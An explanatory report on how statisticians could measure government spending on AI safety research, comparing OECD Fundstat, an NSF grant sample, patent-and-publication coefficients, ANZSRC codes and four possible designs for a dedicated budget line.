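| General AI techniques | Machine learning |
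| AI fields | Computer vision, natural language processing |
| Medical applications | Uses of AI in health research |
| Non-medical applications | Business, social sciences |
| Prerequisites and impact | Education and training, social impact |

None of the themes is safety. The closest example topic is social impact, which could include studies of the harm AI might do, but also studies of jobs or schools. A project on making image recognition harder to fool would more likely come under computer vision.

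The funders may still have paid for some safety research. The technique finds a topic only when enough abstracts share a vocabulary, so a few dozen safety projects could easily have been grouped into larger topics. The pilot's data also end in 2019, before any government had set up an AI safety institute.

### Later uses of Fundstat

The OECD has since used Fundstat to study R&D funding for COVID-19, a newer subject than AI safety. In *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19*, Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues (2023) used automatic classification to find projects about the pandemic, then divided the funding among the research priorities in a World Health Organization plan.

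An estimate for AI safety would need the same steps, but the pandemic was easier to measure. The word "COVID-19" did not exist before 2020 and has only one meaning. "Safety", "robustness" and "alignment" would be non-core terms at best, because they also appear in abstracts about other subjects, such as drugs and bridges, statistics, and DNA respectively. The pandemic researchers also had an official list of priorities to work from, while statisticians measuring AI safety would first have to agree on one.

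A newer version of the method uses a machine-learning model instead of a list of terms. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, trained the model on researchers' own assessments of how relevant their work was to the Sustainable Development Goals. These are 17 aims that the United Nations adopted in 2015, such as good health and action on climate change. The model can use the description of any project in Fundstat to estimate which goals the project is relevant to.

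This approach has a clear advantage over GBARD because it can count one project towards several goals. If a health agency funded hospital software research that also aimed to make AI more reliable, the model could in principle identify both aims. But none of the 17 goals covers AI safety, so someone would have to ask researchers a new question and train the model on their answers. The result would also reflect the researchers' view of their work rather than the funder's.

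The choice of method can change the estimate considerably, as it does for energy and environmental research. According to the OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation*, the median OECD country put less than 7 per cent of its 2023 research budget into these two objectives. When the OECD analysed individual projects in 19 countries and EU programmes, it found that about 20 per cent of the funding went to projects with energy or environmental goals. Many of those projects also served other goals, such as health or industrial competitiveness, and GBARD would have reported some of them only under the other goal.

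Part of the gap arises because project databases leave out university block grants, and a smaller total makes every share larger. In the EU, where block grants are 37.3 per cent of GBARD, removing them would turn a 7 per cent share into about 11 per cent. The two figures also come from different groups of countries, and one is a median while the other is a combined total. Even so, reading projects probably finds a good deal of research that the single-objective rule hides.

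Fundstat can also include the EU's own grants, which GBARD leaves out. The pilot covered CORDIS, so a grant to a network such as ELSA could appear in it.

The OECD still describes Fundstat as experimental and as a complement to official statistics. Funders can also do this kind of analysis themselves. Switzerland's national research funder, the SNSF, has measured the AI-related share of its grants over 14 years and found that it grew in every area of research.

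### A search for safety grants

An unofficial study, *Trust Issues*, has come closer to measuring AI safety funding. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy group, analysed grants from the NSF's computing directorate in the 2018 to 2022 financial years to find out how much of the directorate's AI funding went to "trustworthy AI".

Its researchers searched the NSF's public database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". The search was deliberately broad and returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of them not about AI. They drew 100 grants at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and discarded the irrelevant ones.

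They then sorted the rest by hand into six groups. Four counted as trustworthy AI: robustness and safety, interpretability (understanding why a model gives a particular answer), fairness, and privacy. The other two covered research that makes AI more capable and research that applies AI to another subject. Each grant had one main aim, and some also had a second or third.

About 6 per cent of the AI money went to grants whose main aim was robustness or safety. Interpretability and fairness received about 2 per cent each. Privacy's share grew quickly, from 0.1 to about 5 per cent according to the study's summary, but from under 1 to over 6 per cent according to its main text.

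The federation put the NSF's spending on AI research at nearly $800 million a year. The table applies the study's shares to that figure. The amounts are rough because the $800 million covers the whole NSF, while the shares cover only its computing directorate, which is the main but not the only source of the NSF's AI grants.

| What counts as safety research | Share of AI funding | Approximate amount a year |
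|---|---|---|
| Only programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI | 2.5% | $20m |
| Grants mainly about robustness and safety | 6% | $48m |
| Those grants plus interpretability | 8% | $64m |
| Grants mainly about any of the four subjects | 10–15% | $80m–$120m |
| Grants at least partly about any of the four | 18% | $144m |

The highest amount is seven times the lowest, although the funder and the years are almost the same in every row. The second or third row is probably closest to the working definition of AI safety research, but someone who cared most about biased hiring software could defend using the fourth.

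On the figures in the first row, the NSF spent more than twice as much on robustness and safety as on all its dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI. Much of the safety research was therefore in general computing programmes, where someone searching budget documents for programmes with "safe" or "trustworthy" in their names would not have found it.

Individual grants can also be hard to sort. The federation gives the example of a method that makes a model both more accurate and easier to interpret. Its researchers might record capability as the main aim and interpretability as the second, and the grant would then count only in the last row. Another team could reasonably reverse the two, and the federation describes many of these decisions as judgement calls.

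The samples were also small. If all 100 grants sampled in a year had been about AI and of equal size, a 6 per cent share (six grants) would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 12 per cent. Across all five years, the interval would narrow to between 4 and 8 per cent. The real intervals are wider because some of the sampled grants were not about AI. The study is enough to show that safety was a small part of NSF's AI funding, but it could not have detected a modest increase from one year to the next.

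Combining this study with the OECD's gives a rough estimate for the whole NSF. If 10 to 15 per cent of the agency's money went to AI, and 6 per cent of that to robustness and safety, then safety's share of its spending would have been 0.6 to 0.9 per cent. This is plausible for one American agency around 2019, but it is not a reliable guide to spending by a health ministry or by Italy. It is also out of date for the NSF, because the sample ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the government interest in AI safety that followed.

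Researchers could now use a language model to read every abstract in the NSF's database instead of a sample of 500. This would largely remove the sampling error, but they would still have to decide which row of the table to use.

### Multiplying investment by an AI share

The other official method needs no project descriptions. The OECD and the European Commission published it in September 2025 to estimate how much EU countries invest in AI. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) takes a country's total investment in a category such as R&D or software and multiplies it by an AI intensity coefficient, the percentage representing AI's share of that total.

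For R&D, the coefficient is the average of two shares. If p is the share of a country's patents that are about AI, q is the share of its academic publications that are about AI, and R is its investment in R&D, then:

AI research = R × (p + q) / 2

The patent shares are for 2021, because patent data appear slowly, and the publication shares are for 2023. Across the 27 EU countries, patent shares average 3.1 per cent and publication shares average 14 per cent.

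The table shows the calculation for four countries in 2023. The paper gives the shares and the final estimates. The other amounts are calculated backwards from these, so they are approximate.

| Country | AI share of patents | AI share of publications | Implied R&D investment | AI research, using patents only | AI research, using publications only | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
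| Germany | 2.5% | 15.1% | €123bn | €3.1bn | €18.5bn | €10.8bn |
| France | 2.7% | 12.4% | €52bn | €1.4bn | €6.4bn | €3.9bn |
| Ireland | 3.4% | 13.0% | €52bn | €1.8bn | €6.8bn | €4.3bn |
| Romania | 0% | 14.7% | €2.3bn | 0 | €0.3bn | €0.2bn |

The Irish figure shows that investment in national accounts, the system countries use to calculate GDP, is very different from a research budget. Ireland has about a twelfth of France's population, yet the method implies that it invests as much in R&D. This is probably because multinational companies have moved patents and other research assets to their Irish subsidiaries. National accounts can record these transfers as Irish investment even if the research took place elsewhere.

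Fonteneau and colleagues estimate that AI research spending in the EU as a whole came to €33.4 billion in 2023, of which 16 per cent, or about €5.4 billion, was public. The public share was 26 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Britain.

Fonteneau and colleagues count research as "public" if it belongs to one of three industries: public administration and defence, education, or health and social work. They count research in every other industry as private, whoever paid for it. GBARD is based on who pays, so the two methods can classify the same project differently.

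| Research | GBARD | OECD and Commission method |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry's own AI testing laboratory | Included | Public |
| A government grant to an AI company | Included | Private |
| A government-funded institute whose main activity is research | Included | Private, if its industry code is scientific research |
| A university project that an AI company pays for | Excluded | Public |
| A private hospital's research, from its own funds | Excluded | Public |

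These differences affect the totals. Working back from the €5.4 billion suggests that the method started with roughly €60 billion to €70 billion of public R&D investment, whereas EU governments' R&D budgets (GBARD) for the same year came to €123.7 billion. The €5.4 billion is therefore not an estimate of how much of GBARD went to AI.

### How reliable are the coefficients?

The method relies on the strong assumption that if 5 per cent of a country's patents are about AI, 5 per cent of its research money is spent on AI. A patent for a small improvement to a chatbot therefore counts as much as one for a drug that took ten years to develop. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be inaccurate and that it greatly affects the results.

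Defining an AI patent is difficult. The OECD includes patents in certain core technical classes, and those in related classes if their titles or abstracts contain AI terms. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte and colleagues, 2022) compared different ways of identifying AI patents and concluded that policymakers should consider more than one, because the results depend on the definition of AI.

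Some of the coefficients are clearly wrong as measures of spending. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so the method gives them no AI investment in computer hardware or software. For software, the coefficient is the number of AI patents divided by the number of patents in information technology. Because the OECD defines the two groups separately, the coefficient can exceed 100 per cent. Lithuania's is 133 per cent, which would mean it invested more in AI software than in all software.

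The R&D estimate avoids the worst of this by including publications, but its stated range is misleadingly narrow. To get a minimum and maximum, Fonteneau and colleagues raise and lower each coefficient by a percentage based on how much it varies between countries. For R&D this changes the result by only a few per cent, whereas choosing publications instead of patents would multiply Germany's estimate by six.

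The estimate can also change when spending does not. The paper reports that investment in AI data and equipment fell in 2023, and attributes this largely to a lower share of AI patents. Companies could have spent as much on the same computers as they did in 2022.

Earlier estimates also give reason for caution. The Commission's own research centre estimated all AI investment in the EU at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020, while the new method gives €257 billion for 2023. AI grew in those three years, but most of the difference must come from the method, because the new one puts AI software alone at about €28 billion in 2019. OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* compares the new total with the EU's target of €20 billion a year by 2030 and concludes that Europe had largely met it. But the total is nearly thirteen times the target, so the two figures more likely measure different things.

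The OECD calls the method experimental, and its *Measuring AI investment* lists possible improvements, including estimates for 2024 and 2025 and better coefficients. The European Commission plans to use the method in its AI Observatory, which will monitor AI across the economy, so these figures may soon become more prominent. The OECD does not expect enough countries to identify AI directly in their national accounts before about 2030.

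### An illustration with EU research budgets

Nothing prevents an analyst from applying the same percentages to GBARD. The following calculation is an illustration of what would happen, not an estimate of what governments spend. It uses the EU's €130.2 billion for 2025:

- With the average patent share: €130.2 billion × 0.031 = about €4 billion
- With the average publication share: €130.2 billion × 0.14 = about €18 billion

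The OECD and the Commission would use the average of the two shares, which gives about €11 billion, but there is no evidence that the true figure is halfway between them. Government research might resemble publications more than patents, since universities do so much of it. Its AI share might also be lower than either of the two, because an AI paper costs far less to produce than some other government research, such as a satellite.

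The averages also weight Malta and Germany equally. The patent shares of Germany, France, Italy and Spain are all below 3.1 per cent, so weighting countries by their budgets would probably lower the €4 billion estimate.

To estimate the amount for AI safety research from the amount for AI research, the analyst would need another percentage. The table uses an invented figure of 1 per cent and a figure of 6 per cent, which is the share of the NSF's AI funding that went to robustness and safety.

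| AI share of GBARD | AI research | Safety research, if it is 1% of that | Safety research, if it is 6% of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, 3.1% | €4.0bn | €40m | €242m |
| Average of the two, 8.55% | €11.1bn | €111m | €668m |
| Publications, 14% | €18.2bn | €182m | €1,094m |

The estimates range from €40 million to €1.1 billion. The lowest would mean that all 27 EU governments together spend less than one £66 million institute like Britain's. The highest would mean that AI safety receives more than an eighth as much as health research. With a range this wide, an analyst could use the table to support almost any argument about whether Europe neglects the subject.

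A proper safety coefficient would be difficult to construct from patents or publications. Safety researchers have little reason to patent a test for deception in AI models, because the test is most useful when other laboratories adopt it. Publications are a better guide, but companies and charities, rather than governments, pay for many of them. Papers also vary widely in cost, since a conceptual paper may require only a researcher's salary while an experimental one may require thousands of hours on expensive chips.

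### What each method leaves out

Searching project descriptions can identify safety research but misses whole types of spending. The coefficient method starts from totals that cover far more of the spending, but it doesn't identify what any of the money is for.

| Type of spending | Project descriptions | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| University block grants | Missing, because the government approves no individual project | In the total, with an assumed AI share |
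| Defence research | Missing from the 2021 pilot | In the total, with an AI share that secret work barely affects |
| Research by a government's own staff | Mostly missing, because there is no grant | In the total, with an assumed AI share |
| Grants to companies | Included if the funder's database is | In the total, but as private research |
| AI safety | Possible to find, once there is a definition | No coefficient exists |

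The project databases have gaps in block grants and defence, which together make up about 43 per cent of EU GBARD, or €56 billion. None of the 13 databases in the pilot belonged to a defence ministry, so the OECD would have missed a programme such as DARPA's AI Quantified even with a perfect list of safety terms.

Research done inside government matters more for AI safety than for most subjects, because several countries study it through institutes with their own staff. A project database can record the UK AI Security Institute's grants to outside researchers, but not the salaries of its own staff. An estimate based only on grants could therefore make Britain look less active than a country that spent the same amount through a research council.

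The coefficient method does not have this gap. However, if Britain closed the institute and spent the money on other research, the estimate for AI would stay the same until the change affected the country's patents or publications.

Combining the methods would be better than using either alone. Fonteneau and colleagues suggest mining databases of research projects and government contracts to improve their coefficients. They also describe an estimate for China by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, which took its AI shares from research funding programmes instead of patents. A European version could use Fundstat to measure the safety share of ordinary grants, add the budgets of known institutes, and ask defence ministries to run the search on their own records.

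That would still leave university block grants. Published papers may be the best evidence of what academics do with this money, since most academics publish their research whoever pays for it. An analyst could count the safety papers that acknowledge no outside grant, but would have to guess how much each one cost.

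## Could AI safety research be given its own line?

Statisticians could create a line for AI safety research, and existing classifications show several ways to do it. Australia and New Zealand already have a code for AI among their research objectives, along with codes for the safety of roads, railways and aircraft. Filling in the line would be harder than creating it, because many compilers do not collect information about individual programmes.

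### The Australian and New Zealand codes

Australia and New Zealand share a classification called ANZSRC, which sorts research by type, field and socio-economic objective. The current version, from June 2020, has 840 objectives in 19 divisions, according to the Australian Research Council's *ANZSRC review outcomes paper* (2020).

The objective for AI, code 220403, belongs to a group for information systems, technologies and services that also covers cybersecurity and human-computer interaction. James Cook University's *ANZSRC Socio-Economic Objectives 2008 Codes*, a table that matches the old codes with the new ones, shows that AI had no code of its own before 2020. AI came under computer software and services "not elsewhere classified", a catch-all code that the current version divides among eight new ones.

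That group has no code for AI safety. But the transport division has separate codes for rail, road, water and air safety, alongside those for freight, passengers and infrastructure. It therefore treats making a technology safe as a different purpose from building or using it, and an AI safety code would need the same distinction.

The field of research closest to AI safety is code 460805. The University of Southern Queensland's *460805. Fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems* places it under human-centred computing. The code covers computer systems in general, so a study of whether customers trust online banking could qualify. Its title does not include robustness or control, so technical research on those subjects might belong under another field.

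The table gives an invented project for each of the most relevant codes.

| Part of ANZSRC | Code | Name | Project that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 220403 | Artificial intelligence | A test for deception in language models |
| Objective | 220405 | Cybersecurity | Protecting an AI company's models from theft |
| Objective | 270302 | Autonomous road vehicles | Helping driverless cars to steer in snow |
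| Objective | 270311 | Road safety | Measuring whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths |
| Field | 460805 | Fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems | Finding bias in hiring software |

Because projects have both an objective and a field, a statistician could get a rough figure for one part of AI safety research by selecting projects with AI as their objective and 460805 as their field. This is not possible with NABS, which has no AI objective.

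These codes would not give the same result as budget statistics, though, even if everyone used them correctly. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian and New Zealand Standard Research Classification (ANZSRC)* defines an objective as the purpose "as perceived by the data provider or researcher", whereas GBARD uses the funder's purpose. A computer scientist might choose the AI code for a project that her funder supported to improve hospitals.

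Statisticians also lose most of the detail when they convert the codes for international use. The Australian Bureau of Statistics publishes a table for converting the 840 objectives to the fourteen categories of NABS 2007. None of those categories is for AI alone, so a country's spending under the AI code becomes part of a much larger total. The field code loses detail too, because computing is counted under natural sciences.

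Officials also have to apply a code to the items in a government's budget before they can total the spending under it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *What can the 2025–26 SRI Budget Tables tell us about Australian Government* puts the Australian government's research budget at A$15.1 billion for 2025–26, using the methods of the *Frascati Manual*. To find AI's share of that budget, officials would have to do this with the AI code before converting anything to NABS.

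### How a scattered subject got its own division

The 2020 revision of ANZSRC gave Indigenous research its own heading. In the 2008 version, most codes for the subject were at the lowest level and spread across many divisions. Researchers in Australia and New Zealand complained that this made the subject hard to see, and that governments and universities could not analyse it properly.

The reviewers considered promoting the existing codes to a higher level, creating a new division with cross-references to the others, or creating a new division without cross-references. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander researchers preferred the second option, but the reviewers found the cross-references unworkable and created two divisions without them, one for fields and one for objectives.

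The reviewers' first draft had 67 groups of Indigenous research fields. Some respondents warned that many of these would contain too little data to analyse, which would have left the research as hard to identify in the statistics as before. The reviewers cut the number to 20. Other respondents asked whether the division covered all research by Indigenous people, so the reviewers added a note that the code depends on the subject of the research, not the identity of the researcher.

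AI safety research is similarly scattered, and the reviewers' criteria would have suited it fairly well. The reviewers gave most weight to the views of expert bodies, then to evidence that researchers had organised around a subject, such as institutes and conferences. They made little use of publication counts, so a small subject could qualify if it had an active research community.

The process took four government bodies two years, even though it covered only two countries. They received more than 2,500 suggestions in the first round of consultation and more than 3,500 comments on the draft.

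### Energy research and national accounts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an agency of the OECD, collects figures on energy research separately from GBARD. The OECD lists seven main branches in the IEA's classification: energy efficiency, fossil fuels, renewables, nuclear fission and fusion, hydrogen and fuel cells, other power and storage technologies, and cross-cutting research. None is for safety. Research on safer reactors would come under nuclear fission and fusion, along with research on more powerful ones.

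The IEA's method of collecting figures is a better precedent than its headings. The IEA includes every programme that focuses on producing, transporting, using or saving energy, whereas NABS category 5 includes only those whose main purpose is energy. Under the IEA's definition, its figures could include a defence ministry's research on fuel cells for soldiers, which GBARD counts only as defence. AI safety figures collected the same way could include military and medical programmes.

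The IEA also includes demonstration projects, in which engineers build and run a prototype at or near commercial scale, but records them separately from R&D. Statisticians could do the same with AI testing, so that readers could see what a safety institute spent on routine tests without mistaking that spending for research.

The drawback is that energy research now has two official figures with different definitions, and the OECD has to warn readers not to confuse them. An AI safety figure collected in this way would need the same warning, because readers could not simply subtract it from GBARD.

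National accounts provide a more recent precedent. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new System of National Accounts, the international rules for measuring an economy. It is the first version to recognise AI as an asset. Fonteneau and colleagues describe the guidance behind this change. The guidance makes AI systems an "of which" item within computer software, meaning that the software total already includes them. If a country invested 100 million in software, including 15 million in AI systems, the software total would still be 100 million.

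This item covers the value of AI systems, so it will not measure AI safety research. The guidance puts the cost of producing training data under a separate asset. A study that found a dangerous flaw in a model would presumably count as R&D, which is a third asset.

Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates no later than 2029 or 2030, four or five years after the rules were adopted, though the most advanced statistical offices may publish trial figures sooner. An international line for AI safety research could take at least as long.

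### Four possible designs

A line for AI safety could be a new NABS category, a subdivision of category 13, a secondary objective or a voluntary memo item (an amount reported beside the main table but not added to it). The last three columns of the table show whether each design would include safety research within defence, within health and within university block grants.

| Design | Who would have to agree | What compilers would need to know | Defence | Health | Block grants |
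|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New NABS category | Eurostat, its member states and the OECD's experts | Whether AI safety is an item's main purpose | No | No | No |
| Subdivision of category 13 | The same bodies | Which general research grants are for AI safety | No | No | No |
| Secondary objective | A single country for its own use, or Eurostat and the OECD for comparable figures | Whether AI safety is a second purpose, and ideally its share | Yes | Yes | No |
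| Voluntary memo item | Eurostat and the OECD to add it, and each country to report it | The amount of safety research in each programme | If the ministry reports it | If the agency reports it | Only with a survey of universities |

#### A new category

Several groups would have to agree to a new category, judging by Eurostat's last revision. According to Eurostat, a small group of countries prepared a proposal, which a European task force discussed in May 2006. The OECD's group of national experts on science and technology indicators (NESTI) then discussed it in Berlin. Eurostat's working group agreed on the final structure that November, about three years after work on the revision had begun. The OECD would also have to change the list in its manual, which includes a note that the list may be revised.

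The UK AI Security Institute would be easy to place in the new category because it has its own budget line and its main purpose is to understand the risks of advanced AI. Its £66 million for 2025/26 would move there from category 13 or 6, neither of which describes the institute well.

A new category could miss American programmes. DARPA's AI Quantified would stay in defence, because its main purpose is military. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably stay in category 6, unless NCSES stopped assigning research by agencies' budget codes. The new category could then show tens of millions of pounds for Britain and nothing for the United States. That would be worse than having no category, because readers would conclude that the United States had chosen not to fund AI safety research.

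The category would also be very small. The fourteen existing categories average €9.3 billion each in the EU, and one of Eurostat's aims in 2007 was to make their shares more equal. A broader category for digital technology would be easier to justify, but it would combine safety research with the rest of computing.

#### A subdivision of category 13

A subdivision would leave the fourteen totals unchanged, so it should be easier to agree on. However, category 13 is subdivided by field, and safety is a purpose. If Eurostat added a subdivision 13.7 for AI safety, a grant for detecting deception in language models would fit both there and in 13.1, natural sciences. An "of which" item, like the one for AI in national accounts, would avoid this overlap by keeping the grant in natural sciences and also showing it on a line below that total.

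The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme would fit this design, because all NSF research is already in category 13. NCSES would need a separate figure for the programme, excluding the philanthropic partner's money.

Even then the figure would probably be too low, because it would miss safety research in the NSF's general computing programmes. Finding that research would mean reading individual grants, and the NSF awards many of them only after Congress votes on the budget.

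A subdivision would also miss any institute that its government treats as industrial policy. If the ONS put the UK AI Security Institute in category 6, its budget would not appear under AI safety.

#### A secondary objective

The OECD already allows countries to give each budget item a secondary objective, but it must come from the same list of fourteen. Eurostat and the OECD would therefore have to add AI safety as a permitted secondary objective. A single country could also add it in its own national records.

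This design would suit AI Quantified. Its primary objective would still be defence, so the main table would not change, and its secondary objective would be AI safety. A health ministry's research on keeping hospital software from harming patients could also have AI safety as its secondary objective.

The difficulty is deciding how much money the label applies to. Suppose a government funds three programmes:

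| Programme | Budget | Part that is AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping military drones under control | 20 million | 20 million |
| AI for hospitals | 100 million | 10 million |
| Driverless trains | 50 million | 5 million |
| Total | 170 million | 35 million |

If statisticians counted the full budget of every programme that includes AI safety research, they would report 170 million, almost five times the amount spent on it. Counting only programmes that are mainly about safety would give 20 million and leave out the safety research in other programmes. Dividing each programme's budget by purpose would give the right figure, but statisticians would have to estimate the split for every programme.

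ANZSRC's reviewers had the same difficulty with research that spans several subjects. They found no way to solve it within the classification, and concluded that in most cases users could assign several codes to a project or divide the project among them. Dividing is much better for AI safety, because assigning several codes without dividing the project inflates the total.

#### A voluntary memo item

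The OECD's suggested form for reporting GBARD has a place for memo items, such as spending on equipment and buildings, money from regional governments, and tax relief. A memo item for AI safety could include safety research from any category, without moving the money out of that category or counting it twice in the total.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is a good test case because it combines research with advice and testing. Its research could stay in category 6 or 11 of the main table. The memo item would list the same research under AI safety, and a second row could show the institute's testing and other related activities, as the IEA does with demonstration projects. Canadian departments already report R&D and related activities separately, so they would mainly have to identify which programmes were about AI safety.

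Countries could begin by counting institutes and programmes with known budgets, then add parts of larger programmes as records improved. Each country would have to list the bodies it had asked for data, to prevent misleading comparisons. A country that had not asked its defence ministry should leave that part blank instead of reporting zero.

Countries may leave a voluntary item blank, as Finland does with the special topics in its quality report. A memo item is still the most practical of the four designs because it can include defence and health research, it does not change existing figures, and a few countries can start without waiting for the rest.

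### Would it be too much work?

The OECD considered adding more detail to GBARD and decided against recommending it. Users had asked for breakdowns by recipient sector, policy instrument, level of government and whether funding was competitive. In trial collections, only some countries could supply most of these figures from budget data. The others would have had to gather more information from ministries, agencies and administrative records.

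This is strong evidence that a compulsory AI safety line would fail in many countries, but weaker evidence against a voluntary one. The breakdowns covered how governments distribute research money, not what the research is about, so the trials did not show whether countries could identify spending on a single topic. The OECD also kept two of the breakdowns, level of government and mode of funding, as optional entries in its suggested form.

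The extra work would vary between countries. Finland's office and the ONS already send questionnaires, so each could add a question. Most recipients, such as a forestry institute, could answer "none" immediately. A research council with thousands of grants would have to search its records, although it could use the same kind of text search that Fundstat uses.

The OECD suggests that countries wanting more detail survey government bodies, including those not known to do research themselves. Such surveys take time, and some countries would search more thoroughly than others. This would be a serious problem for AI safety figures, because a more thorough search alone could make a country appear to lead in funding.

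Delay is easier to deal with. University funding figures often arrive late, so the OECD's form allows countries to report GBARD without them at first. Statistical offices could also leave AI safety out of their preliminary figures and report it with the final ones, twelve months after the year ends. By then, research councils would also have chosen more of their projects.

### Disagreements about the definition

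Even the definition of AI varies between official statistics. The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The guidance for national accounts describes AI as a computer program that imitates human recognition, reasoning and communication. Software that predicts faults in an electricity grid clearly fits the OECD's definition, but whether it fits the national accounts definition is debatable.

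The explanatory notes for a new line would also have to specify whether it covered protecting models from hackers, reducing bias in hiring software, or using AI to detect biological threats. In the Federation of American Scientists' data, the broadest definition gave a funding total seven times as large as the narrowest.

Statisticians would not need to agree on a single definition. They could publish a narrow figure for research on reliability and control and a wider one that also included fairness and privacy, and readers could choose the one that suited their question. But two or three rows are probably the limit, because finer divisions would leave too little money in each row, as ANZSRC's reviewers found with their 67 groups.

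Some people argue against any fixed definition. The OECD team that built the search behind Fundstat preferred a list of terms to a survey because AI changes quickly, and Fonteneau and colleagues warn that AI is developing faster than statisticians can collect data on it. In ANZSRC, for example, AI shared a leftover code for twelve years.

A definition based on purpose should last longer than one based on technology. "Keeping AI systems under human control" could still be a useful description after today's language models are obsolete, whereas a list of current techniques would soon need replacing. Statisticians could keep examples in a separate document and update them more often. The OECD already has online annexes to its manual, which it can change without publishing a new edition.

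### Relabelling and breaks in the figures

If governments published a figure for AI safety, agencies would have a reason to influence it. An agency might describe ordinary software testing as safety research to get money from a minister who cared about the subject, or avoid the word "safety" if the government disliked it. The American centre has already dropped the word from its name, so a search limited to programmes with "safety" in their titles would miss it.

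The risk of exaggeration is greatest with a secondary objective, because an agency could add the label without reducing any other figure. With a new category, an agency that claimed 10 million for AI safety would have to report 10 million less for something else. A memo item has the same weakness as a secondary objective, but requiring agencies to name the programmes behind each amount would let outsiders check the figures, except those for secret military programmes.

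A new category would also interrupt existing series. If Britain moved its institute out of category 13, recorded spending in that category would fall by £66 million with no change in policy. Eurostat and the Australian and New Zealand reviewers published conversion tables for comparing figures from before and after their revisions. These tables work well when a whole heading moves, but AI safety has never had its own heading, so statisticians would have to reclassify old programmes one by one.

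Memo items and secondary objectives avoid this because the main categories stay the same, but their early figures would still need careful reading. If a country reported 20 million in the first year and 40 million in the second, part of the increase might come from agencies learning how to answer the question.

### When could the official lists change?

Eurostat has revised NABS at intervals of six, eight, nine and fifteen years, most recently in 2007. The current version is now older than any earlier version was when Eurostat replaced it. In October 2025 the Australian Bureau of Statistics was still correcting its conversion table to NABS 2007. If a revision began in 2027 and took as long as the last one, it would be ready in about 2030.

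Fonteneau and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that statisticians were developing methods under the *Frascati Manual* to measure AI investment as a whole, and that these would take time to finish, approve and introduce. The methods could produce a figure for AI research without separating out safety research.

National offices do not need to wait for either process. The ONS and Statistics Canada already ask government bodies about their research every year, so each could add a question on AI safety to its next survey and publish the answers alongside its usual tables.
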